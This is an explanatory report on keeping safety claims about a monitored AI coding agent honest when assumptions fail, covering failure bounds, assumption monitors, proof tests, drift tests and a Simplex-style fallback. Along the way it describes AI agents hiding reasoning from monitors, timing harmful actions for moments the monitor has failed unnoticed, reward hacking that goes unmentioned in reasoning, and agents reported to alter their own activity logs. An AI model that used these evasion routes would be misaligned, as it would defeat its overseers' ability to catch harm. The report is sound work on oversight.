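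*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) fills the gap by assuming the worst case, a system that always fails. If the engineer has doubt *x* that the failure rate is below *y*, the chance of failure on the next occasion is at most x + y − xy. This rule is severe, since claiming a failure rate of one in 1,000 would require 99.91% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000. The coding company has 10% doubt about a miss rate of 5%, which gives at most 14.5%, or 14.5 misses a month. This is higher than 10.5 because the rule assumes that a failed monitor catches nothing, so the company can use it without knowing that a failed monitor would still catch 40.

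Bishop and colleagues consider the rule too conservative to be useful on prior belief alone, but the failure rate it supports falls quickly with failure-free experience. An engineer who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005 can at first claim only a rate of about 0.0105. After 50 representative demands without a failure, that drops to about 0.00057. The calculation assumes that failures are recognised infallibly, which would be hard to ensure for an AI monitor. A month without known misses may mean only that nobody found them, so the company would need audits that did not depend on the monitor.

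They also describe a real case in which a safety claim was weakened but not abandoned. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor has a computerised protection system, which was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim than before. Regulators accepted the lower requirement, and later testing supported it with high confidence. Without the simpler system, the same doubt could have stopped the plant from getting its licence.

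### The objection that nobody knows P(A)

There is no record of how often an agent's reasoning stops being informative, so the 10% in the example may look like a guess. The same goes for any figure for the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake nobody has found. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how people should treat some estimates.

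*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a more general defence of using rough probabilities. Those used in risk management come from expert judgement and are often imprecise and disputed. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they must work with what they have. This justifies using a rough number but does not make it more precise.

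A sensitivity analysis shows which decisions depend on *p*, the chance that the assumption fails. If the company does not respond, the main monitor misses 5 + 55p harmful actions on average, while the action-only detector misses 30 whatever *p* is. The main monitor is better as long as *p* is below about 45%, so a manager who thinks *p* is 1% and one who thinks it is 30% should both keep it. If they are also unsure that the monitor would miss 60 actions when the assumption fails, they can assume that a failed monitor catches nothing, which lowers the threshold to 26%.

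The managers would disagree about whether to promise customers an average of at most ten misses. Without a response to failures, the company can keep that promise only if *p* is at most about 9%, which lies between their two estimates. The company could spend money on narrowing the range, or it could make the range matter less by halting the agent when violations occur. If it halted the agent in 80% of violations, it could keep the promise with *p* as high as 71%.

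Bounds can also show what someone would have to argue to call a risk acceptable. Since both terms of the formula are at least zero, P(harm) is at least P(harm | not A) × P(not A). Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Then the chance of a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would have to be below 0.15% even if the argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues pointed out that nobody had given a substantive reason to think the chance was that low, though they did not claim that it was higher.

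Extra uncertainty could lower a risk estimate of 50%, but if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The effect of a failed assumption is even easier to judge for the coding company, because it has measured its monitor with and without informative reasoning, and the monitor clearly does worse without it.

### Listing the weaker claims beforehand

The formula averages over failures without limiting what happens in any one of them. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed a way for designers to set those limits in advance. Their *relaxation lattice* is a family of specifications, one for each set of constraints that the program might be able to satisfy, with more permissive specifications for weaker sets. The program meets its preferred specification when conditions are good, but may also do things that are "undesired but tolerated"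 when they worsen. Herlihy and Wing applied the method to crashes, timing problems, and security breaches in which someone acquires unauthorised powers.

*Eventually Linearizable Shared Objects* (Serafini, Dobre and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example of a guarantee with two levels, using a taxi service whose computers share a list of requests. Normally, only one cab may answer each call. If a fault stops the computers from coordinating, two cabs may answer the same call, which wastes a journey but keeps the service available. Once the fault ends, duplicates must stop.

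The coding company's conditional certificate, described earlier, is also a small lattice. Its four assumptions can hold or fail in 16 combinations, and it offers a guarantee for only two of them. Herlihy and Wing's method would make the missing guarantees visible but would not supply them. Even in a lattice, one small failure can lead straight to a specification that permits almost anything.

Designers can often choose what to give up. Zhou and colleagues imagine a software collection in which the March version of the Perl package is unavailable. One rule would return the whole collection to its February state, which is out of date but known to have existed. A looser rule would combine the January version of Perl with the April version of Python. This loses less work, but the two versions were never current at the same time and may not be compatible. They measure the loss by counting the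 updates missing from the recovered state, and find that stronger guarantees usually lose more updates.

The relaxation lattice is the easiest formal model of bounded loss to apply to AI agents, because it doesn't require a mathematical description of the agent. The company needs evidence for each weaker claim and a way to tell which conditions still hold. Telling which conditions hold remains the hard part for visible reasoning.

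### Limiting failures by counting violations

Synthesis, in computer science, means building a system automatically from a formal specification. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, define graceful degradation for such systems as a ratio. A system is *k-robust* if, at every point in its operation:

system failures ≤ k × assumption violations + d

Here *d* is a fixed number of extra failures allowed regardless of the violations. This is a small allowance that is not part of the strict definition of graceful degradation. A lower *k* is better. Bloem and colleagues also prove that in any finite-state system, failures grow either in proportion to violations or without limit.

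Their example is a controller that receives requests from two users. It must grant each request in the next step but never grant both at once. The design assumption is that the users never ask at the same time. They compare three controllers that all meet this specification. If both users ask at the same time just once, the first controller can go on failing forever, even if the users never break the rule again. The second may ignore both requests, so it can fail twice for each violation. The third grants one of them and fails once. A designer who checked only the original specification would have no reason to prefer the third.

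*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) implements a simpler form of the idea in a design tool. The tool builds systems in which a finite number of assumption violations can cause only a finite number of broken guarantees.

The coding company could use this approach for the ordinary software around its agent. For example, a program could hold each action until its log entry arrives. A lost entry would then delay that action and affect nothing else. A badly designed program might respond to a lost entry by matching every later entry with the wrong action, so one violation would invalidate all later checks.

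To use the ratio, the company must count violations. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues explain that this is impossible for an assumption that something will happen *eventually*, since it may still happen later. The company could never observe a violation of "staff eventually answer every alarm", so it would need to add a deadline, such as "staff answer every alarm within ten minutes". A similar fix is harder for the assumption about reasoning, because nobody can count misleading explanations as they occur. A language model is also far too large and poorly understood for the kind of analysis that proves a value of *k*.

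### Limiting lost coverage when the data change

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error around any predictive model's output. To get a 90% margin, a user collects the model's errors on past cases, finds a margin that contains slightly more than 90% of them, and applies it to the next case. The margin then has at least a 90% chance of covering the true answer, provided that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

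Drift breaks this assumption. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, tested the method on records of Australian electricity use and found that its coverage fell well below 90% for a long stretch. They then proved a limit on how much coverage a violation can cost:

lost coverage ≤ sum over past cases of (weight × distance)

The user chooses how much each past case counts, and its weight is its share of the total, which includes the new case at full value. The distance measures how much the probabilities for the whole dataset would change if that past case and the new one swapped places. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event, and ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. When the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and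 the original guarantee holds in full.

The coding company could use the method to set its alarm threshold. Suppose it has suspicion scores for 99 past harmful actions and wants at least a 95% chance of flagging the next one. Because it recently gave the agent a new kind of work, the 50 older actions have a distance of 0.2 from the new case, while the 49 recent ones have a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the chance falls short of 95% by at most (50 × 0.2 + 49 × 0.02) / 100, or about 11 percentage points, so the monitor has at least an 84% chance of flagging the next harmful action. If the company ignores the older cases, the shortfall is at most 49 × 0.02 / 50, or about two points, and the chance is at least 93%.

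The improvement leaves the company with half as much data and a less reliable threshold. Giving every past case a weight of zero would eliminate the loss, but the monitor would then have to flag everything the agent did.

In practice, nobody would know the distances. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "meaningless" if the limit is extremely large, and that users must choose the weights without looking at the data. They think rough knowledge is usually enough. If change is gradual, for example, it makes sense to give recent cases more weight.

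This could work for the company's assumption that its tasks resemble the ones it tested, as long as the work changes slowly and for ordinary reasons. The company would also need a fair sample of past harmful actions, including ones the monitor missed. If it used only those the monitor caught, the threshold would look better than it was.

### An agent that chooses when to act

An agent working against its monitor could behave well, or misbehave in obvious ways, while the company collects its data, and then abruptly do something quite different. The distances could then approach 1. The coverage limit would still be mathematically correct, but it would offer no protection because it would allow the monitor to miss everything. Giving more weight to recent cases would not help, since the agent produced those too. Barber and colleagues include a result for one form of adversarial contamination,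 but it relies on stronger assumptions about the data.

Robust synthesis is better suited to this situation because it designs for the worst case. Bloem and colleagues (2014) count this as a weakness, since a system designed for hostile surroundings may do less than it could in friendly ones. But designing for the worst case seems appropriate when the agent might be hostile. Robust synthesis covers only the moves that the designers included in their model, though, and a capable agent might find others.

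Timing also undermines the company's estimate of 10.5 misses. The company assumed that the agent takes 100 harmful actions every month, whether or not its reasoning is informative. Suppose the agent still averages 100 a month, but saves them all for the one month in ten when its reasoning misleads the monitor. It then takes 1,000 harmful actions in that month and gets 600 past the monitor, an average of 60 a month. If the company notices 80% of these failures at once and halts the agent, the average falls to 12. But if the agent can tell which failures the company has noticed, it can wait for an unnoticed one, and the average returns to 60.

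## Detecting that an assumption no longer holds

The coding company can switch detectors or halt its agent only once it knows that an assumption has failed. In the estimates above, it had an 80% chance of finding out at once. An *assumption monitor* checks whether an assumption still holds, rather than checking the agent's behaviour. Most of the time it finds no violation, but this doesn't establish that the assumption holds, because the monitor could have missed one.

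### What a lack of alarms is worth

That inference is only as strong as the check's ability to detect a failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's reasoning has become uninformative, and that the check detects 80% of such failures and never raises a false alarm. If there is no alarm, the chance of a failure is:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

The dashboard looks the same in all three cases, but the figure is 8.2% if the check detects only 20% of failures, and still 10% if somebody switched the check off last week.

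Repeating the check helps if each run has an independent chance of finding the failure. Ten such runs of the weaker check, all without an alarm, would bring the figure down to about 1.2%. But if the check cannot detect half of the ways in which the reasoning could become uninformative, no number of runs without an alarm can bring the figure below about 5%.

Sometimes a failed assumption goes unnoticed because nobody has built a test for it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a benchmark for how well models can control their visible reasoning. A model with a lot of control could, in principle, leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this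 when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Established, violated or unknown

An assumption monitor therefore needs three possible verdicts. *Established* means recent, relevant evidence supports the assumption to a standard the company set beforehand. *Violated* means the evidence shows the assumption is false. *Unknown* covers everything else, including missing, outdated and inconclusive evidence. The coding company might define these verdicts as follows.

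| Assumption | Established | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor is running and sees complete logs | Every action in the past minute has a matching review | An action took effect without a review | The counts are missing or more than a minute old |
| The work resembles the test | The test included this type of task | The agent has begun a type of task that the test left out | Nobody has classified the new work |
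| People answer alarms in time | Staff answered this week's test alarms within ten minutes | A test alarm went unanswered | Nobody sent a test alarm this week |
| The reasoning reflects what drives the actions | This month's test of the current version supports a catch rate of 95% | The test shows a clearly lower rate | The version has changed since the test, or the test was too small to tell |

A check on a safety assumption needs a separate verdict for missing evidence, in addition to "holds" and "violated". If missing evidence counts as "holds", the assumption will appear to hold for as long as the check is switched off. If it counts as "violated", every delayed network message will be reported as a violation, and staff will learn to ignore that verdict. A separate verdict lets the company respond by collecting the missing evidence. The company also needs a deadline for collecting it,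 or the agent could run for months on assumptions that nobody has checked.

Old evidence belongs under "unknown" because it may describe a system that no longer exists. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can cause a well-supported safety claim to lapse while a robot is in service, including changes in its software, tools, task scope and the behaviour of the people around it. It argues that evidence about one configuration does not automatically carry over to the next. As in RobotCorp's safety case, the company should therefore give the verdict an expiry date and end it early if the model or its permissions change. For formal guarantees, Gopinath similarly recommends giving the system, its assumptions, its specification and its certificate a single version number, and requiring matching checks before a new version takes over.

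### Why a passed check does not cover the next action

A check shows only that an assumption held when the check ran. If the monitor passes a check at nine o'clock and crashes a second later, the agent's next action goes unwatched even though the monitor passed its latest check.

The coding agent takes about 23 actions a minute. If the company needs three minutes to notice the crash and stop the agent, about 70 actions go unreviewed, and the chance that any of them is harmful is about 0.7%. If it needs 12 hours, nearly 17,000 go unreviewed, of which 1.7 are harmful on average. Whether three minutes is fast enough depends on the type of harm. A response prevents harm only if:

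detection delay + response time < time from failure to harm

Detection delay is the time between an assumption's failure and its discovery. A company may have days to withdraw an insecure product change before release, but an AI agent can delete a customer's records in seconds. Response time also depends on people, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

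When harm arrives faster than any response, the check has to come before the action. Gopinath proposes an architecture in which a component can change state only after the proposed change has passed the checks that govern it. The company could similarly hold each deletion until the monitor has reviewed it. It would then no longer have to assume that the monitor is running, but it would still have to assume that the reasoning behind each deletion is genuine, because nobody can reliably test this for a single action.

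### Signals that the monitor is running

The simplest way to monitor an assumption is with a *heartbeat*, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals. A second program raises an alarm when the messages stop, so the method works even if the first program has crashed too badly to report an error.

But a monitor can keep sending heartbeats while a broken connection gives it empty logs. The company would get better evidence by numbering the agent's actions and comparing how many the agent carried out with how many the monitor reviewed. It should keep those counts where the agent cannot change them. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of its internal work, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

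Even an accurate count shows only that the monitor looked at everything. A monitor that reviews every action and approves them all would pass.

### Planted test cases

The company can test whether the monitor still detects harmful actions by mixing records of known harmful actions into its ordinary input, without carrying out the actions, and counting how many it flags. These planted records can also test the staff, who should respond to the resulting alarms as they would to any other.

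Suppose the company plants ten cases a week and investigates if the monitor flags seven or fewer. If the monitor catches 95% of such cases on average, the company will investigate in about 1% of weeks. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the chance of an investigation in the first week would be nearly 99%. But if it fell only to 90%, which doubles the number of misses, the company would investigate in only 7% of weeks.

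The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a monitor meant to detect models cheating in AISI's evaluations. Researchers identified examples of cheating by hand and used them to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI rightly treats the monitor's detections as a lower bound on the amount of cheating, since the monitor is known to miss some.

A measured catch rate applies only to cases like the ones in the test. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports an AISI study in which one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on the test cases. The coding company's 95% catch rate might vary similarly across cases.

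Planted cases can also miss a decline in the agent's visible reasoning. If the company plants the same 100 records every month, it tests the monitor that reads the reasoning but not the agent that writes it. The agent's reasoning could become worthless while the monitor still flagged 95 of the old records, whose reasoning was informative. To test the agent, the company needs fresh reasoning from the version now in service.

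### Periodic proof tests

Some safety equipment does nothing until an emergency, so a fault in it can go unnoticed. An emergency valve in a chemical plant might be stuck for months before anyone needs it to close. Engineers therefore operate such equipment on a schedule to prove that it works, and they call this a *proof test*.

If failures are rare and equally likely at any time, a failure happens halfway between two tests on average, and remains hidden for half the interval. This gives a simple formula:

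share of time in undetected failure ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

Suppose the coding company's main monitor fails once in 20 months, and the company tests it every month. The monitor is then in undetected failure about 2.5% of the time (0.05 × 1 / 2). If it misses five harmful actions a month when working and 60 when failed, it misses 6.4 a month on average over the long run. With weekly tests, the share of time in undetected failure falls to about 0.6% and the average to 5.3.

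The formula leaves out the time needed to respond. If the company takes another week to interpret a failed test and switch detectors, the share under monthly testing rises from 2.5% to nearly 4%. Once tests are frequent enough, deciding faster helps more than testing more often.

A test that cannot find every type of failure creates a bigger problem. Suppose the monthly test finds four failures out of five, and the fifth remains hidden until the company replaces the whole system after a year. The share of time in undetected failure is then:

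(0.04 × 1 / 2) + (0.01 × 12 / 2) = 8%

Six of the eight percentage points come from failures the test cannot detect. Testing every day would almost eliminate the other two points but leave these six unchanged.

The failure rate is also hard to estimate for AI. A valve rusts at a fairly steady pace, and its manufacturer has records of thousands of others. An agent's reasoning is more likely to change suddenly, when the supplier updates the model. A company that tests on the first of each month and installs a new model on the second will run that model untested for almost a month, so it should also test after every update.

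### Sequential tests for changed data

The assumption that the agent's work resembles the test can fail gradually, as customers ask for new things. The company could compare recent tasks with the original ones every week, using a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. But over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93% if the weekly results are independent.

With a *sequential test*, the company can check for a change after every new task without this problem. One type, the *conformal martingale*, works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

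1. The company gives each new task a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the tasks in the test.
2. It ranks the task against all earlier ones. If the tasks are exchangeable, as conformal prediction also assumes, every rank is equally likely.
3. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time a task ranks in the more unusual half, it multiplies the stake by 1.5. Otherwise it multiplies the stake by 0.5.

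If nothing has changed, these bets are fair and the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that an alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 20 has at most a one in 20 (5%) chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs. If the work changes so that 80% of new tasks rank in the more unusual half, the stake typically grows by about 20% per task and reaches 20 after about 16 tasks.

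Detection is slower when the change follows a long quiet period. During such a period, the stake typically shrinks by about 13% per task, because a loss more than cancels a win. After 100 ordinary tasks, less than a millionth of the stake is left, and the same change would take more than 90 tasks to detect. The company can restart regularly with a fresh stake, but the 5% limit then applies to each run separately, so false alarms become likely in the long run. New tasks also join the record used for ranking, so the new kind of work starts to look normal if the alarm doesn't come soon.

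The test can detect only changes that affect the score. If the score measures the length and topic of a task, the test will not detect a change in how much damage a mistake could do. An alarm also does not necessarily mean that the monitor has become less accurate, since it may handle the new tasks well. An alarm should move the verdict from "established" to "unknown" and prompt testing with a new set of planted cases.

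### Testing visible reasoning

Developers have only indirect evidence that an agent's reasoning reflects what drives its actions, but indirect evidence is sometimes good enough. Gopinath describes early work on autopilots that estimated the unmeasured parts of an aircraft's state by feeding its measurable outputs into a mathematical model that ran alongside it. This required a good model of the aircraft. No comparable model connects a language model's written reasoning to its actions, so developers rely on behavioural tests and on what they know about its training.

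One useful test compares a monitor's results with and without access to the agent's reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, makes this comparison in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which measures the share of runs that a monitor fails to catch for different pairs of agents and monitors. In the coding company's case, the monitor's catch rate is 70 percent without the reasoning, 95 percent when the reasoning is informative, and 40 percent when it is not. Tracking the gap between the rates with and without reasoning is better than tracking the rate with reasoning alone. If both rates fell together, the likely cause would be harder test cases. If only the rate with reasoning fell, the likely cause would be a change in the reasoning.

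This kind of test works only if the agent reasons as it does in deployment, but current models often suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation. OpenAI has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning after learning they are being monitored.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it doesn't affect what the model does. Anthropic looked for signs in Mythos 5.2's internal activity that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without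 that estimate, a good test result supports only the claim that the model's reasoning is informative when it thinks somebody is checking, and the coding company needs to know whether it is informative the rest of the time.

### When graders saw the reasoning

Evidence about training could fill some of this gap, so it mattered that OpenAI and Anthropic had accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders.

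Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, reports the extent of both mistakes in its review of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts that GPT-5.4 Thinking made during the relevant training. At Anthropic, the 8% figure for Mythos Preview also applies to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A mistake as widespread as Anthropic's is easy to find by checking episodes at random, because a sample of 100 would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. An earlier mistake at Anthropic affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes of Opus 4.6, so a sample of the same size would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. To find something that rare, a company needs an automated check, such as changing only the reasoning in a large number of episodes and seeing whether the grader's score changes. Until such a check existed, the correct verdict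 on "graders do not see the reasoning" was "unknown", whatever the company's policy was.

After finding its mistake, OpenAI looked for damage in three ways.

- **The graders' scores.** OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions.
- **The models' monitorability.** A score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
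- **Deliberate exposure.** In separate experiments, OpenAI exposed reasoning to graders on purpose and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood Research judges that these results removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the mistake would otherwise have caused. The results make a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a small or specialised loss.

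The comparison of graders could easily miss an effect of 1%, because two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which such an effect would matter. Suppose the model mentions a hidden desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gives those attempts a lower score. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

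In this scenario, the grader would penalise about 15 in every million attempts (1.5% × 0.1%). The review's figure of 150 in a million is ten times too high. The correction weakens the concern, but some concern remains because Redwood Research suspects that the whole training run was enormous, and OpenAI treats its size as commercially sensitive. The deliberate experiments don't settle the question either, because they covered properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a tendency to mention hidden goals might change after much less training.

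Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to take a damaging action. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals. This is fairly reassuring for the coding company, which uses the reasoning to catch harmful actions, but less so for a developer trying to find out whether a model has dangerous goals before releasing it.

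Google's experience shows that the danger is real under stronger pressure. Cheng quotes the company's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model's reasoning affected its rewards. Signs of *reward hacking*, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking fell by 61% in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

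A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded this as an improvement, because mentions of cheating had fallen by more than half. Google could tell it wasn't one because it examined the solutions separately. The coding company should also examine solutions separately whenever its main monitor begins to raise fewer true alarms.

Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning would not be enough to establish the assumption. Redwood Research points out that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning. Training a model to produce better-looking answers can also change how it reasons. Both effects may be larger than the effect of OpenAI's accident.

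### How the evidence changed during 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)*, a statement endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommended monitoring models' visible reasoning alongside other methods but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In the first large set of tests, in 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned at length. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not make models much harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for safety.

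By November, OpenAI expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This matters because the company describes monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could help a model escape this monitoring. The first is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and the second is controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first ability grows as initial training makes models better at predicting text, and some changes to their internal design also increase it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI reached its conclusion even though it calls both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that *can* hide its reasoning may not do so.

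The link with text prediction might provide an early warning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence for this link and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text long before the product is finished, so it could plan for weaker monitoring in advance. Every method described above detects a failure only after it has happened.

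On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported AISI's own results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. They stress the need for oversight because developers cannot guarantee how agents will behave, as shown by incidents such as the July 2026 one that AISI (2026) investigated in its own testing.

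The clearest change is in how much models can reason without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and results on mathematics problems may not carry over to other work, but the increase is too large to be explained by imprecise estimates.

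Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although doing so over tens of thousands of words remains difficult. AISI told the models to do this, so the result doesn't show how often they do it unprompted. In a separate simulated test with a monitor that read only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. METR found no evidence that Astra had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, assurance would be declining even as safety improved, and a company could not use its monitor to demonstrate the improvement.

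AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core safeguard, most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The coding company should therefore judge its agent's reasoning separately for each kind of misbehaviour. Slipping an attack into a product through a series of innocent-looking changes probably takes long planning, some of which is likely to appear in the agent's written reasoning. A recent test on such cases could still justify a verdict of "established". Deleting a customer's records takes almost no planning, so an agent that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down could do it without mentioning it in its reasoning. For such actions, the verdict on a new model should start at "unknown", even if its predecessor passed every test.

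## Falling back to a simpler detector

The coding company plans to rely on its action-only detector when its verdict on the agent's reasoning changes to "violated". The argument is that this detector never reads the reasoning and misses 30 harmful actions a month whether or not the reasoning is informative, so the company can claim 30 misses a month after the switch. That conclusion depends on four premises, each of which could be false.

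1. **The simpler detector does not depend on the failed assumption.** It may depend on it indirectly. If engineers trained it on actions that the main monitor had flagged, the reasoning influenced which examples it learned from. The staff who handle its alarms may also still be reading the agent's explanations.
2. **The company knows its catch rate under present conditions.** The figure of 70 comes from an earlier test. A new model that writes less informative reasoning may also be better at getting past an action-only monitor, as recent models were in the AI Security Institute's simulated test.
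3. **It is ready for use.** A detector that nobody has run for months may be looking for logs that have since moved.
4. **The switch comes in time.** Until then, the company misses about two harmful actions a day instead of one, so a delay of two weeks adds 14 misses.

A verdict of "unknown" does not by itself justify switching to the simpler detector, because the main monitor remains better until the chance of failure reaches about 45%.

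### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a version of this argument whose premises they can sometimes prove. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture so that factories and armed forces could upgrade control software without stopping the equipment. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the "upgrade paradox" this creates. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, even a good upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

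Simplex pairs the new program with a simpler one that only has to keep the system safe. Sha and colleagues compare the simpler program to an airliner's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keeps passengers alive.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the list, so that it cannot add, remove or change any item, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

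A controller's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command.

1. An unverified *advanced controller* runs the machine.
2. Engineers verify a simple *baseline controller* and work out its *recoverable region*, the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe.
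3. At regular intervals, a verified switching program measures the machine's state. It calculates whether the machine could leave the recoverable region before the next check.
4. If it could, the baseline controller takes over at once. Otherwise the advanced controller continues.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at its top speed of 20 metres per second, and its baseline controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. If the switching program checks every half second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the baseline controller must take over if the wall is less than 50 metres away at any check. Waiting until the wall is 40 metres away could be too late. Islam, Murthy and colleagues use the same kind of look-ahead for more complicated machines in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, with a mathematical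 proof of safety to mark out the recoverable region.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha and colleagues also built a demonstration in which a computer balanced an upright pendulum, and invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran.

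To rely on the guarantee, Sha says, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have allowed for. A physical fault can also change how the machine responds, which would make the calculated region wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore adds an uncertainty monitor that can trigger the switch separately from the usual rule, and a fallback controller designed to tolerate certain physical failures. In this report's terms, the uncertainty monitor is an assumption monitor.

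### What carries over to a language-model agent

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to controllers built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI agents. This still requires a verified safe controller. For a car, that could be a program that brakes, but nobody has a verified program that can take over a half-finished software project.

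The action-only detector does not fill this gap because it only monitors the agent and does not replace it. After a Simplex switch, the untrusted controller no longer runs the machine, whereas after the company's switch, the untrusted agent carries on as before while a different program reads its logs. A simple program that stops the agent and leaves its files and services in a safe state would be a closer counterpart to the baseline controller.

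The recoverable region is also missing, because there is no model that predicts what a coding agent could do to a company's systems the way physics predicts where a car could be in half a second. The idea still partly works where the company can undo an action. For example, the company could let the agent edit a separate copy of the product freely, and delete records only if a recent backup has passed a restoration test. It would not have to judge whether each edit was right, just as Simplex does not have to judge each steering command. This approach does not help with leaked passwords or customer data, because a backup cannot make them secret again.

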